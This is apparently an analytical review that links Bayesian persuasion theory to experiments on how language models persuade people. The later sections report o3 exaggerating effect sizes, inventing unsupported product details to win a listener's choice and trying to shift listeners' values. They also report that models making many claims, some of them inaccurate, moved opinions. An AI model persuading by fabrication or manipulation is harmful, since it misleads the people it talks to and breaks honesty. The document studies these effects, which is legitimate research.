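The algorithm in Xu and Dean's analysis had information about how its preferences differed from the judge's. Economists have used a model called Bayesian persuasion to work out what a persuader loses without such information. In this model, a sender decides what evidence a receiver will see, and the receiver updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and then acts. The sender can predict exactly what she will conclude from any evidence and knows which actions are open to her. Since the sender has a complete model of her perception and action, one can add or remove a model of her goals and measure the difference.

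### The prosecutor's best investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the model with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. Both start out thinking guilt is 30% likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

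Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with a test that comes back positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A positive result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people.

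No other test does better. Suppose a share P of defendants get results that lead to conviction. At least half of them must be guilty, or the judge would not convict, so P/2 can't exceed the 30% who are guilty and P can't exceed 60%. More generally, if F(x) is the chance that the receiver acts when her belief is x, the sender looks for the largest value of

Σ wᵢ F(xᵢ), subject to Σ wᵢ xᵢ = 0.3,

where the test leads to belief xᵢ with probability wᵢ. The constraint says that the judge's beliefs must average out to her starting belief. It is the only limit that her rationality places on the prosecutor.

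The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she is right about the 40 she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts, which is still 70. But she isn't deceived, because half of the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are in fact guilty. The prosecutor has steered her with honest evidence, so this arguably falls short of manipulation, but it shows the limit of what a persuader can do to someone who can't be fooled.

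The result depends heavily on commitment. The prosecutor must choose the test before he knows the result, the judge must know which test he chose, and he can't misreport what it shows. If he could see the truth and say anything he liked, he would say "guilty" every time, so a rational judge would ignore him and convict nobody. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where researchers must register a drug trial before it begins. They also prove that no other communication game lets a sender gain more from a rational receiver, so without commitment the prosecutor still can't win convictions in more than 60% of cases.

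### Hiding the threshold

The prosecutor needs to know that the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. If her threshold is 51%, his test never raises her belief high enough, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. He can guard against this by designing the test to raise her belief to 51%, which lowers the conviction rate only slightly, to 0.3/0.51, or about 59%.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) proves that this kind of insurance works in almost every persuasion problem with finitely many states and actions. A sender who knows the receiver's preferences to within a small enough margin can do nearly as well as one who knows them exactly.

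Their counterexample is a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and who controls how much her referees reveal. She values a long contract at 1, a short one at 0.1 and rejection at 0. The recruiter rejects anyone he knows to be unqualified, and is almost indifferent between the two contracts for someone he knows to be qualified. If he leans very slightly towards the long contract, full disclosure gets her that contract half the time, for an average value of 0.5. If he leans very slightly towards the short one, he never offers the long contract, whatever he believes about her, and her average value stays below 0.1. Her error about his preferences is tiny, but because it is about which contract he prefers, no choice of referees can make up for it.

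The prosecutor loses more convictions when he is less sure of the judge's threshold. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the prosecutor designs the test so that a positive result raises the judge's belief in guilt to some x in this range, a share 0.3/x of defendants test positive, and the judge convicts them with probability (x − 0.4)/0.2. The overall conviction rate is the product, 1.5 − 0.6/x. Aiming for the average threshold, 0.5, yields only 30%. The rate rises to 50% at x = 0.6, then falls because fewer defendants test positive. The prosecutor therefore does best by satisfying the strictest judge he might face.

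If he knew each judge's threshold t, he could get her to convict in a fraction 0.3/t of cases. The average over all the thresholds is 0.3 × ln(0.6/0.4)/0.2, or about 61%. Knowing only that a judge's threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore gets him 20 percentage points more than full disclosure would, and knowing her exact threshold adds about 11 more.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, the same calculation gives a conviction rate of 0.3(x − 0.3)/(0.7x), which rises until x = 1. The prosecutor therefore does best by revealing the truth, which gives a conviction rate of 30%. If he knew each threshold, he would average about 52%.

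Secrecy also helps the judge. A judge whose threshold is 0.5 is right 70% of the time when the prosecutor knows it. When he knows only that it is between 0.4 and 0.6, he designs a more accurate test and she is right 80% of the time. With the wide range, he tells her everything and she is always right. This supports the weaker-model claim, since a persuader without a detailed goal model has to give this judge better evidence. But *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (2022) finds that when a sender doesn't know the receiver's initial beliefs, increasing the sender's ignorance can hurt both of them.

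### Hiding the direction

In both illustrations, the prosecutor knows that stronger evidence of guilt makes conviction more likely. A sender might not know even this much about the receiver. For example, suppose a café owner at a beach wants visitors and can arrange a public forecast of whether the beach will be crowded. People initially think a crowd is 30% likely. Half of them come only if they think the chance is above 50%, and the other half only if they think it is below 50%.

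No forecast helps the owner, because at every belief except exactly 50%, when nobody comes, half the public comes and the other half stays at home. He gets 50% attendance whether the forecast is perfect, vague or absent. If he knew each person's taste and could send private forecasts, he would tell the crowd-haters nothing, and all of them would come. He could use the prosecutor's method to bring in almost 60% of the crowd-lovers, for an average of nearly 80%. Knowing each person's taste would therefore raise attendance by nearly 30 points, a larger gain than knowing the threshold gave in either version of the courtroom.

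Like the host with two lies about a dog, the café owner doesn't know what each person wants, and he too does better when most people want the same thing. If 95% of people like crowds, one public forecast can bring in almost 59% of the population. Knowing everyone's taste would only raise that to almost 62%.

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* without assuming the sender knows how common each taste is. Their receiver decides whether to adopt something, such as a product. They measure the sender's *regret*, which is the chance of adoption it could have achieved if it had known the receiver's preferences, minus the chance it actually achieves. They look for the signal that minimizes regret against the worst possible receiver.

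With two states of the world and no knowledge of the receiver, the lowest possible regret is 50 points. If the starting belief is 30%, the sender can achieve this with a signal that moves the belief to 0 half the time and to 60% the other half. A receiver who adopts at either of these beliefs adopts at least half the time, so the sender loses at most 50 points. A receiver who needs more than 60% would have adopted less than half the time even if the sender had known her threshold.

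The sender's minimum regret rises with the number of states. With n states, regret is at least 1 − 2/√n, which is 80 points for 100 states and 98 points for 10,000. The proof uses a receiver for whom one state is very good, several are terrible and the rest are mediocre, and the sender doesn't know which are which. For example, suppose a restaurant's surprise dish is equally likely to be any of 100. A customer mildly dislikes ninety of them, is allergic to nine, and loves the last so much that she would order for a small chance of getting it. A restaurant that knew her tastes could tell her only whether tonight's dish is one of the nine, and she would order whenever it wasn't, which is 91% of the time. A restaurant that knew nothing about her couldn't tell which dishes to group together, and almost any group it announced would either include a dish she is allergic to or leave out the one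 she loves.

But if the sender knows how the receiver ranks the states, regret is never more than 1/e, or about 37 points, however many states there are. The sender doesn't need to know how much better one state is than another, or how good is good enough. This is the strongest general result for the view that rough knowledge of goals is enough. For example, a seller gets this guarantee just by knowing that every buyer prefers higher quality.

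The guarantee is less impressive when the receiver is hard to persuade. To achieve it, the sender randomly varies how much it pools together. In the courtroom, the prosecutor would randomly draw the share of defendants who test positive from between 37% and 100%, with smaller shares more likely. Under this formula, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 would convict about 23% of defendants on average, which is 37 points below the 60% that was possible and worse than full disclosure. Babichenko and colleagues also show that no signal can guarantee a fixed fraction of what an informed sender would get. Knowing the direction of the judge's preferences rules out the worst losses, but a prosecutor who also knew that the threshold was between 0.4 and 0.6 would do far better.

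Direction can also be ambiguous when a product has several attributes. Babichenko and colleagues show that regret can approach 100 points with only two attributes, even if the sender knows that the receiver likes more of each, presumably because the attributes may conflict. If faster cars are always less comfortable, knowing that buyers like both speed and comfort doesn't reveal which cars they prefer. When the attributes vary independently, the sender again has a useful guarantee.

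A sender can sometimes avoid the problem by letting receivers consult their own tastes. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a firm decides how much consumers can learn from a trial, such as a test drive, about how well its product suits them. The firm doesn't need to know whether a driver cares about speed or comfort, because drivers judge the car by whatever they care about. It does know that people prefer a car that suits them. The best trial for the firm persuades some people that the product isn't for them and leaves the rest just keen enough to buy. Designing this trial still requires knowing how good a match people require and how common good matches are.

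### Hiding what else the receiver will see

A sender might also be wrong about things other than the receiver's preferences. In Dworczak and Pavan (2022), *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, the sender knows the receiver's preferences but worries that she may have other sources of information. The sender first narrows its options to the signals that do best in the worst case. It then chooses whichever of these would work best if its expectations are right.

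In the original courtroom, this leads the prosecutor to reveal everything. Suppose he uses the 60% test and a hostile witness then identifies just 2% of the guilty defendants who tested positive. The judge convicts those few, but the chance of guilt for the others who tested positive drops from 50% to about 49.5%, so she acquits them. The conviction rate falls from 60% to 0.6%. If the prosecutor reveals everything, the witness has nothing to add and the conviction rate stays at 30%.

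This is the same 30% he was left with when the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, so in this example a gap in the observation model can hurt him as much as a large gap in the goal model. However, Dworczak and Pavan's sender gives absolute priority to the worst case, while a prosecutor who thought a hostile witness unlikely might reasonably take the risk.

A cautious sender may still withhold some information. In a second courtroom example, the defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, and otherwise equally likely to have committed a misdemeanour or a felony. The judge gives the maximum sentence if she is confident enough of guilt and thinks a felony at least as likely as a misdemeanour. A cautious prosecutor reveals who is innocent but hides which crime the guilty committed, so they all get the maximum sentence if no witness appears. The worst a hostile witness can do is reveal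 the crime, which leaves the prosecutor no worse off than if he had revealed it himself.

### A receiver who believes everything

So far the receiver has known how the sender chooses its messages. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) compares these rational receivers with naive ones, who take each message at face value. The sender exaggerates to naive receivers until it reaches the limit of what it can say, while its messages to rational receivers convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in, as in Xu and Dean's analysis.

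A naive judge would believe a prosecutor who said that every defendant was certainly guilty. She would convict everyone and be right 30% of the time instead of 70%. This is deception in the full sense, since the prosecutor knows that most of the defendants are innocent. He also no longer needs to know her threshold for conviction, because certainty meets any threshold.

The café owner still needs to know whether people tend to like or dislike crowds. If he tells a naive public that the beach will certainly be crowded, those who like crowds come and the others stay away. The table compares the illustrations, using rounded figures.

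| Who the receivers are | Rational, individual goals hidden | Rational, each goal known (average) | Rational, full disclosure | Naive, individual goals hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges with thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% | 61% | 30% | 100% |
| Judges with thresholds from 0.3 to 1 | 30% | 52% | 30% | 100% |
| Half like crowds, half dislike them | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% like crowds, 5% dislike them | 59% | 62% | 32% | 95% |

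If the sender knew each person's goal, every figure in the last column would be 100%. Gullibility therefore makes knowing the threshold useless, but it can make knowing the direction more useful. With an evenly divided public, knowing the direction adds 50 points when people are naive and 30 when they are rational.

All this assumes that the sender can talk only about the crowd. If the owner could also say "you will enjoy the beach today", a naive public would believe it and everyone would come. This message works whatever people's tastes are, like the host's lie about the thing the guest is looking for. A rational public would ignore it if the owner said it every day.

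Other kinds of naivety in the receiver don't always help the sender. The receiver in *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) updates on messages correctly but starts with a mistaken idea of how two aspects of a problem are connected. If this makes him overestimate how often he and the sender want the same action, he is easier to persuade and ends up worse off, but if it makes him underestimate this, he gains at the sender's expense.

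### Learning from repeated encounters

A sender who doesn't at first know what a receiver wants can learn from how people respond. *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020) describes a sender who faces a new receiver in each round. An adversary chooses the sequence of receiver types in advance, and the sender knows what each type wants but not which type is coming. After each round, the sender learns either the receiver's type or only what the receiver did.

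In both cases, the sender's average result approaches that of the best single signalling rule chosen with hindsight. If the sender learns the types, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. If the sender sees only actions, halving the shortfall with the 2020 paper's method takes about 32 times as many rounds. *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) later achieved the 1/√T rate for a single receiver of unknown type.

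Because the comparison is with a single rule, the sender learns about the crowd and not about the next person to arrive. After a million visitors, the café owner facing an evenly divided public would still get 50%, since no single forecast does better. A prosecutor facing a new judge each time, with the judges' thresholds spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, could learn to get 50% but not 61%. Repetition gives the sender the generic knowledge that helps a great deal in some of these examples and not at all in others.

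Castiglioni and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no algorithm that runs quickly in every round can guarantee this kind of learning in all cases. Their sender starts with a complete list of the things people might want, which is already a substantial goal model. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) requires neither this list nor the assumption that the sender knows how likely each state is. Its sender learns from repeated play how the receiver responds to different beliefs.

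Other papers study senders who lack different information. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a sender who knows what the receiver wants but not what she initially believed, and who narrows down the possibilities using records of how similar people acted. The sender in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) doesn't know what outside information the receiver gets, and experiments in the early rounds before settling on a strategy.

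A sender learns most when he faces the same receiver repeatedly. Suppose the prosecutor always faces one judge, whose threshold is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. He designs a test whose positive result raises her belief to 0.5. If she convicts, her threshold is at most 0.5, and he aims for 0.45 next time. If she acquits, he aims for 0.55. Each positive result halves the range, so after five he knows her threshold to within 0.01 and can do almost as well as a prosecutor who knew it exactly. This works only if she decides each case on its merits. If she saw what he was doing, she could acquit a few defendants she would normally convict, so that he would think she was stricter than she is and give her better evidence from then on.

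## Language models that persuade without knowing what the listener values

The receivers in Bayesian persuasion follow fixed rules. Real listeners also ask questions, mention what matters to them and sometimes change their minds about what matters. A persuader who starts without knowing their goals may therefore do better than the theory suggests. Researchers can test this by giving a language model different amounts of information about the people it talks to.

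The most tightly controlled test is a game called MindGames. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* to measure whether a persuader can work out what someone believes and wants, then use that to change what that person does. The listener in MindGames has values and makes a choice, unlike the characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks.

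### Three proposals and nine facts

A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals on a subject such as AI policy. Each proposal can raise, lower or leave unchanged three things: the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the listener knows five. The listener likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things. A proposal gains a point for each change the listener would welcome and loses one for each change they would dislike. Effects the listener doesn't know about count as zero.

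The persuader wants the listener to choose A, one of three proposals. The researchers generated the games by computer so that the listener first prefers a second proposal, would choose the third if they knew everything, and chooses A only after learning the right two facts.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the listener wants faster development, more trust and more safety. The listener doesn't know that proposal A speeds up development, that proposal B speeds up development and raises trust, or that proposal C reduces safety. To complete the example, suppose that the only other effect of any proposal is that C raises trust, which the listener already knows.

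| What the listener has learned | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, if the listener keeps their first choice in a tie |
| A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by disclosing two true facts and saying nothing about B. Which facts to disclose depends on the listener's values. If this listener disliked fast development, the same two disclosures would leave A at −1 and the other proposals at 0.

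In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see which facts the listener has and what they value. In the *hidden* condition, the persuader sees neither and has to ask or guess.

Guessing rarely works. If a persuader names n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of naming both helpful facts and neither of the two harmful ones is

P = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

This is highest at n = 6, where it is only 7.5%. Saying more helps up to that point, but beyond it, saying more is increasingly likely to reveal the harmful facts.

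### A bot that only weighs facts

In the first experiment, the listener was a program that added up the scores and kept its first choice in a tie. It accepted every fact it was given and ignored every other kind of argument. It answered truthfully if the persuader asked what it knew or valued, but volunteered nothing. The persuaders were 124 people, who played about 400 games in total, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which played about 200 games in each condition.

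When the bot's knowledge and values were revealed, o3 won 65% of games and people won 22%. When both were hidden, o3 won 6% and people won 29%. So o3 was much better than people at using a model of the bot's goals, but much worse at forming one.

In hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 and disclosed 5.3. o3 tended to argue before asking questions. In one game, it opened by praising A for speeding up development and raising trust, and only afterwards found out that the bot disliked both. It then claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects. Effects in the game have no sizes, so this claim had no effect on the bot.

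An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern in the 2025 study, winning 78% of revealed games but doing no better than chance in hidden ones. Moore and colleagues then changed the instructions to find out why it did poorly in hidden games. A hint that it might ask about the other player's preferences didn't help much. But when they made it choose on every turn between disclosing a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of hidden games. They tried this on only 20 games, but the improvement is large. It suggests that leaving a goal model out of a system gives little protection if the system can ask for the missing information and the listener answers honestly.

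People did no better when they could see the bot's values than when they couldn't. Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully understand the instructions, and a player might have to track up to seventeen pieces of information. Their results are therefore a poor measure of how much it helps to know someone's goals.

### People in place of the bot

The second experiment used human listeners. Each received a set of values to adopt and earned a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In the third experiment, listeners used their own values, which the researchers estimated beforehand by asking them whether they wanted each thing to increase or decrease. The table shows the share of games each persuader won.

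| Listener | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | People, hidden | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

The model that had failed with the bot won about half of its hidden games against people, though it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. In both experiments, it was significantly better than human persuaders in the revealed games but not in the hidden ones.

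Seeing the listener's knowledge and values raised o3's success rate by 59 percentage points against the bot, but by only 15 points against people with assigned values, which was not a significant difference. In the third experiment, it appears to have raised the rate by 51 points, but this figure comes from very few games. o3 won 17 of the 18 games in which it saw this information and 10 of the 23 in which it did not.

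The numbers are small because Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the listener's choice before any discussion didn't match their values. The rule makes sense because a listener who has misunderstood the game can't show whether the persuader understood the listener. In the third experiment, though, it removed about three-quarters of o3's completed games, but only about half of those with human persuaders. When Moore and colleagues put these games back, seeing the listener's knowledge and values no longer made a significant difference to o3 (p = 0.13). Its lead over people remained significant in revealed games and became significant in hidden games (p = 0.007). The evidence that o3 can persuade people without this information is therefore stronger than the evidence that the information helped it.

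### Why people were easier to move

To find out what had changed, Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the facts that persuaders disclosed to people. In the hidden games of the second experiment, the bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Most of what persuaded the human listeners would therefore have had no effect on the bot.

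Human listeners volunteered information that the bot would not have. A listener might ask, "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?", which reveals both what they value and what they don't know. Some of o3's success without a model of the listener's goals may therefore have come from listeners revealing those goals. This can't be the main explanation, because a persuader who had used such remarks to pick the right two facts would have convinced the bot as well.

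Listeners could also gain by agreeing with the persuader. In the worked example, A is better for the listener than C, although B is better still. A person who has heard only that A speeds up development sees a tie between A and C and may switch to A to please the persuader, while the bot stays with C. In the second experiment, people made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games and a different but apparently equally good choice in another 20%. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the bot's.

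This is reassuring about people's judgement, but the comparison makes the persuaders look better than they should. By design, a listener who ends up with A would have chosen a different proposal if they had known all the facts. They can be better off than when they started and still be worse off than if the persuader had left nothing out.

Persuaders may also have changed what listeners valued. In one conversation, o3 tried to make someone care less about tight safety controls by arguing that they often hide problems. Moore and colleagues think such changes happened most in the third experiment, where o3 won 66% of its games overall but would have won only 12% against a bot with the same estimated values. Part of that gap could come from errors in the estimates, since three survey answers are a crude summary of what someone cares about. If persuaders did change people's values, a model of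 the values people started with would have been less useful than it looks.

Another possible reason, seen in the published conversations, is that o3 made things up. In a game about ocean energy, the materials covered only whether each proposal would raise or lower energy production, marine health and local income. When the listener asked how proposal B would help marine life, o3 said that its turbines had shields to protect fish and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. The listener chose B. The bot would have ignored these details, but a person could not check them and had some reason to find them reassuring. This may not be deception in the strict sense, because it is unclear whether o3 believed its claims were false, but the listener could easily have come away with a false belief.

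In the same conversation, o3 began by promising more clean energy, healthier seas and more jobs, which a persuader can assume nearly any stranger wants. In the first experiment, by contrast, the bot's values were arbitrary, and in one game it disliked student achievement, teacher satisfaction and economic competitiveness. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing what people usually want, so when it isn't told a particular listener's values, it still has a goal model of people in general. That knowledge probably helped in the third experiment. It is a weaker explanation for the second, where listeners were assigned values, although some may have slipped back into their own.

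The experiments have a more basic limit as a test of the sufficiency claim, because the revealed condition told persuaders both what the listener knew and what the listener valued. The results therefore don't show how much of o3's 59-point gain against the bot came from knowing what the listener valued. Moore and colleagues didn't include a condition that revealed only the listener's knowledge, which would have given o3 something close to a perception-and-action model. They also tested only one language model in the 2026 experiments, the April 2025 version of o3, and newer models may be better at asking questions before they argue.

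### Personal details added to a general argument

Larger studies, which did not use a game, have varied how much a persuader knows about a listener. Early results favoured tailoring messages to the listener. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to people's personality, political orientation or moral concerns.

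In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Some opponents could see details such as the participant's age, gender and political affiliation. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), the preliminary version of the study, reports that GPT-4 had instructions to use these details to tailor its arguments. When GPT-4 had the details, its odds of getting higher agreement were 81.2% greater than those of a human opponent without them.

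Without the details, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than people. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* took this to suggest that personalisation was crucial to its performance. Testing that requires a direct comparison between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them, because one result can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be chance.

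Salvi and colleagues originally reported that comparison as significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct figure as p = 0.07. Personal details raised the odds of higher agreement by an estimated 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). A listener who would otherwise have had an even chance of reaching a given level of agreement would have a chance of about 60%, though anything from 49% to 69% is compatible with the data. The study therefore can't rule out either a large benefit from personal details or no benefit.

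A much larger study gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. They tried three ways of using personal information:

- They gave the model the listener's initial opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the listener's own explanation of it.
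- They trained models on earlier conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They trained a reward model to use all of this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Personal information moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point in any experiment. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, so personal information added about a twentieth of that. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, more than five times as much as personal information did.

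| Study | What the persuader learned about the listener | What this added |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic details | 48.7% higher odds of agreement, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion and reasons, in some cases with demographic and political details | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Moore and colleagues, people with assigned values | Known facts and values | 15 percentage points more wins for o3, not significant |

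The two studies of political argument conflict less than their headline results suggest. They use different measures, but Salvi's interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit. Hackenburg's study had far more participants and probably gives the better estimate for political arguments with strangers.

That small benefit doesn't show that a listener's goals hardly matter. Age and political affiliation are only rough clues to what someone wants, and an opinion about a policy isn't the same as the values behind it. The listener's own explanation comes closer. Every listener in Hackenburg's study also talked with the model, for about seven exchanges on average, so a model given no personal information at the start could pick some up from their replies. The 0.43 points measure only what the extra information added to these conversations. Conversations moved people about 3 to 3.6 points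 more than a single 200-word message did. Some of that difference may have come from the model responding to what people said, though a conversation also leaves more room for facts.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both, much as a wrong goal model hindered the assistants on Du's grid. A persuader with doubtful information about someone may therefore do better to ignore it.

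Other reviews leave open whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which messages matched to people's values or personality worked better, but also large studies that found little benefit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for systematic tests of personalisation. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that most studies have tailored messages to people's opinions or demographic details, while assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can now store memories about their users. An assistant that has helped someone with their work, money and relationships for a year could know much more about their goals than any persuader in these experiments did.

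### Many claims instead of the right one

If personal information adds so little, something else must make these models persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. The models were instructed to persuade people with information, and they moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who talked with a model about donating gave 21.3 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation, while those who talked with canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The study did not test the effect of personal information.

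The models' main advantage seems to be how much they can say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages. Under those limits, they were no more persuasive than debaters coached on the models' methods. Across the groups in the study, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation between 13 group averages doesn't prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasiveness, but the experiment with shorter and slower messages also suggests that it did.

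Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a long list may look like a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular listener. If the third is right, a persuader could make up for lacking a model of the listener's goals by making more claims. Suppose there are 40 possible arguments and only one would move a given listener. A persuader who knows the listener well needs only that argument, while one who knows nothing about the listener and picks at random has a 30% chance of including it with 12 arguments and a 92.5% chance with 37.

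This works only if the other 36 arguments do no harm. In MindGames extra information can do harm, because a listener who hears everything chooses B, and o3's habit of disclosing a lot failed against the bot. Disclosing a lot seems to do less harm with human listeners, but persuaders who disclosed more facts to them weren't significantly more successful once Moore and colleagues controlled for the persuader and message length. With only nine facts in the game and short messages, persuaders may not have been able to say enough for volume to matter.

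Approaches that depend on understanding the listener were no more persuasive. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is weak evidence on its own because the persuaders chose their own approach, but Hackenburg and colleagues assigned strategies at random in the 2025 study. Models that reframed an issue in moral terms did worse than models told only to be persuasive, as did models that used deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experiences.

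The effects of a single conversation mostly wore off. When the researchers recontacted participants in the opinion experiments five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. People who had talked with a model about the charity were no longer detectably more generous after four and a half months.

Giving people honest reasons isn't manipulation, and many of these reasons were honest. But the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Listeners also couldn't tell when a persuader was unreliable, since the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A persuader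 that relies on making many claims can therefore mislead people without learning any more about their goals than an honest one would need to.
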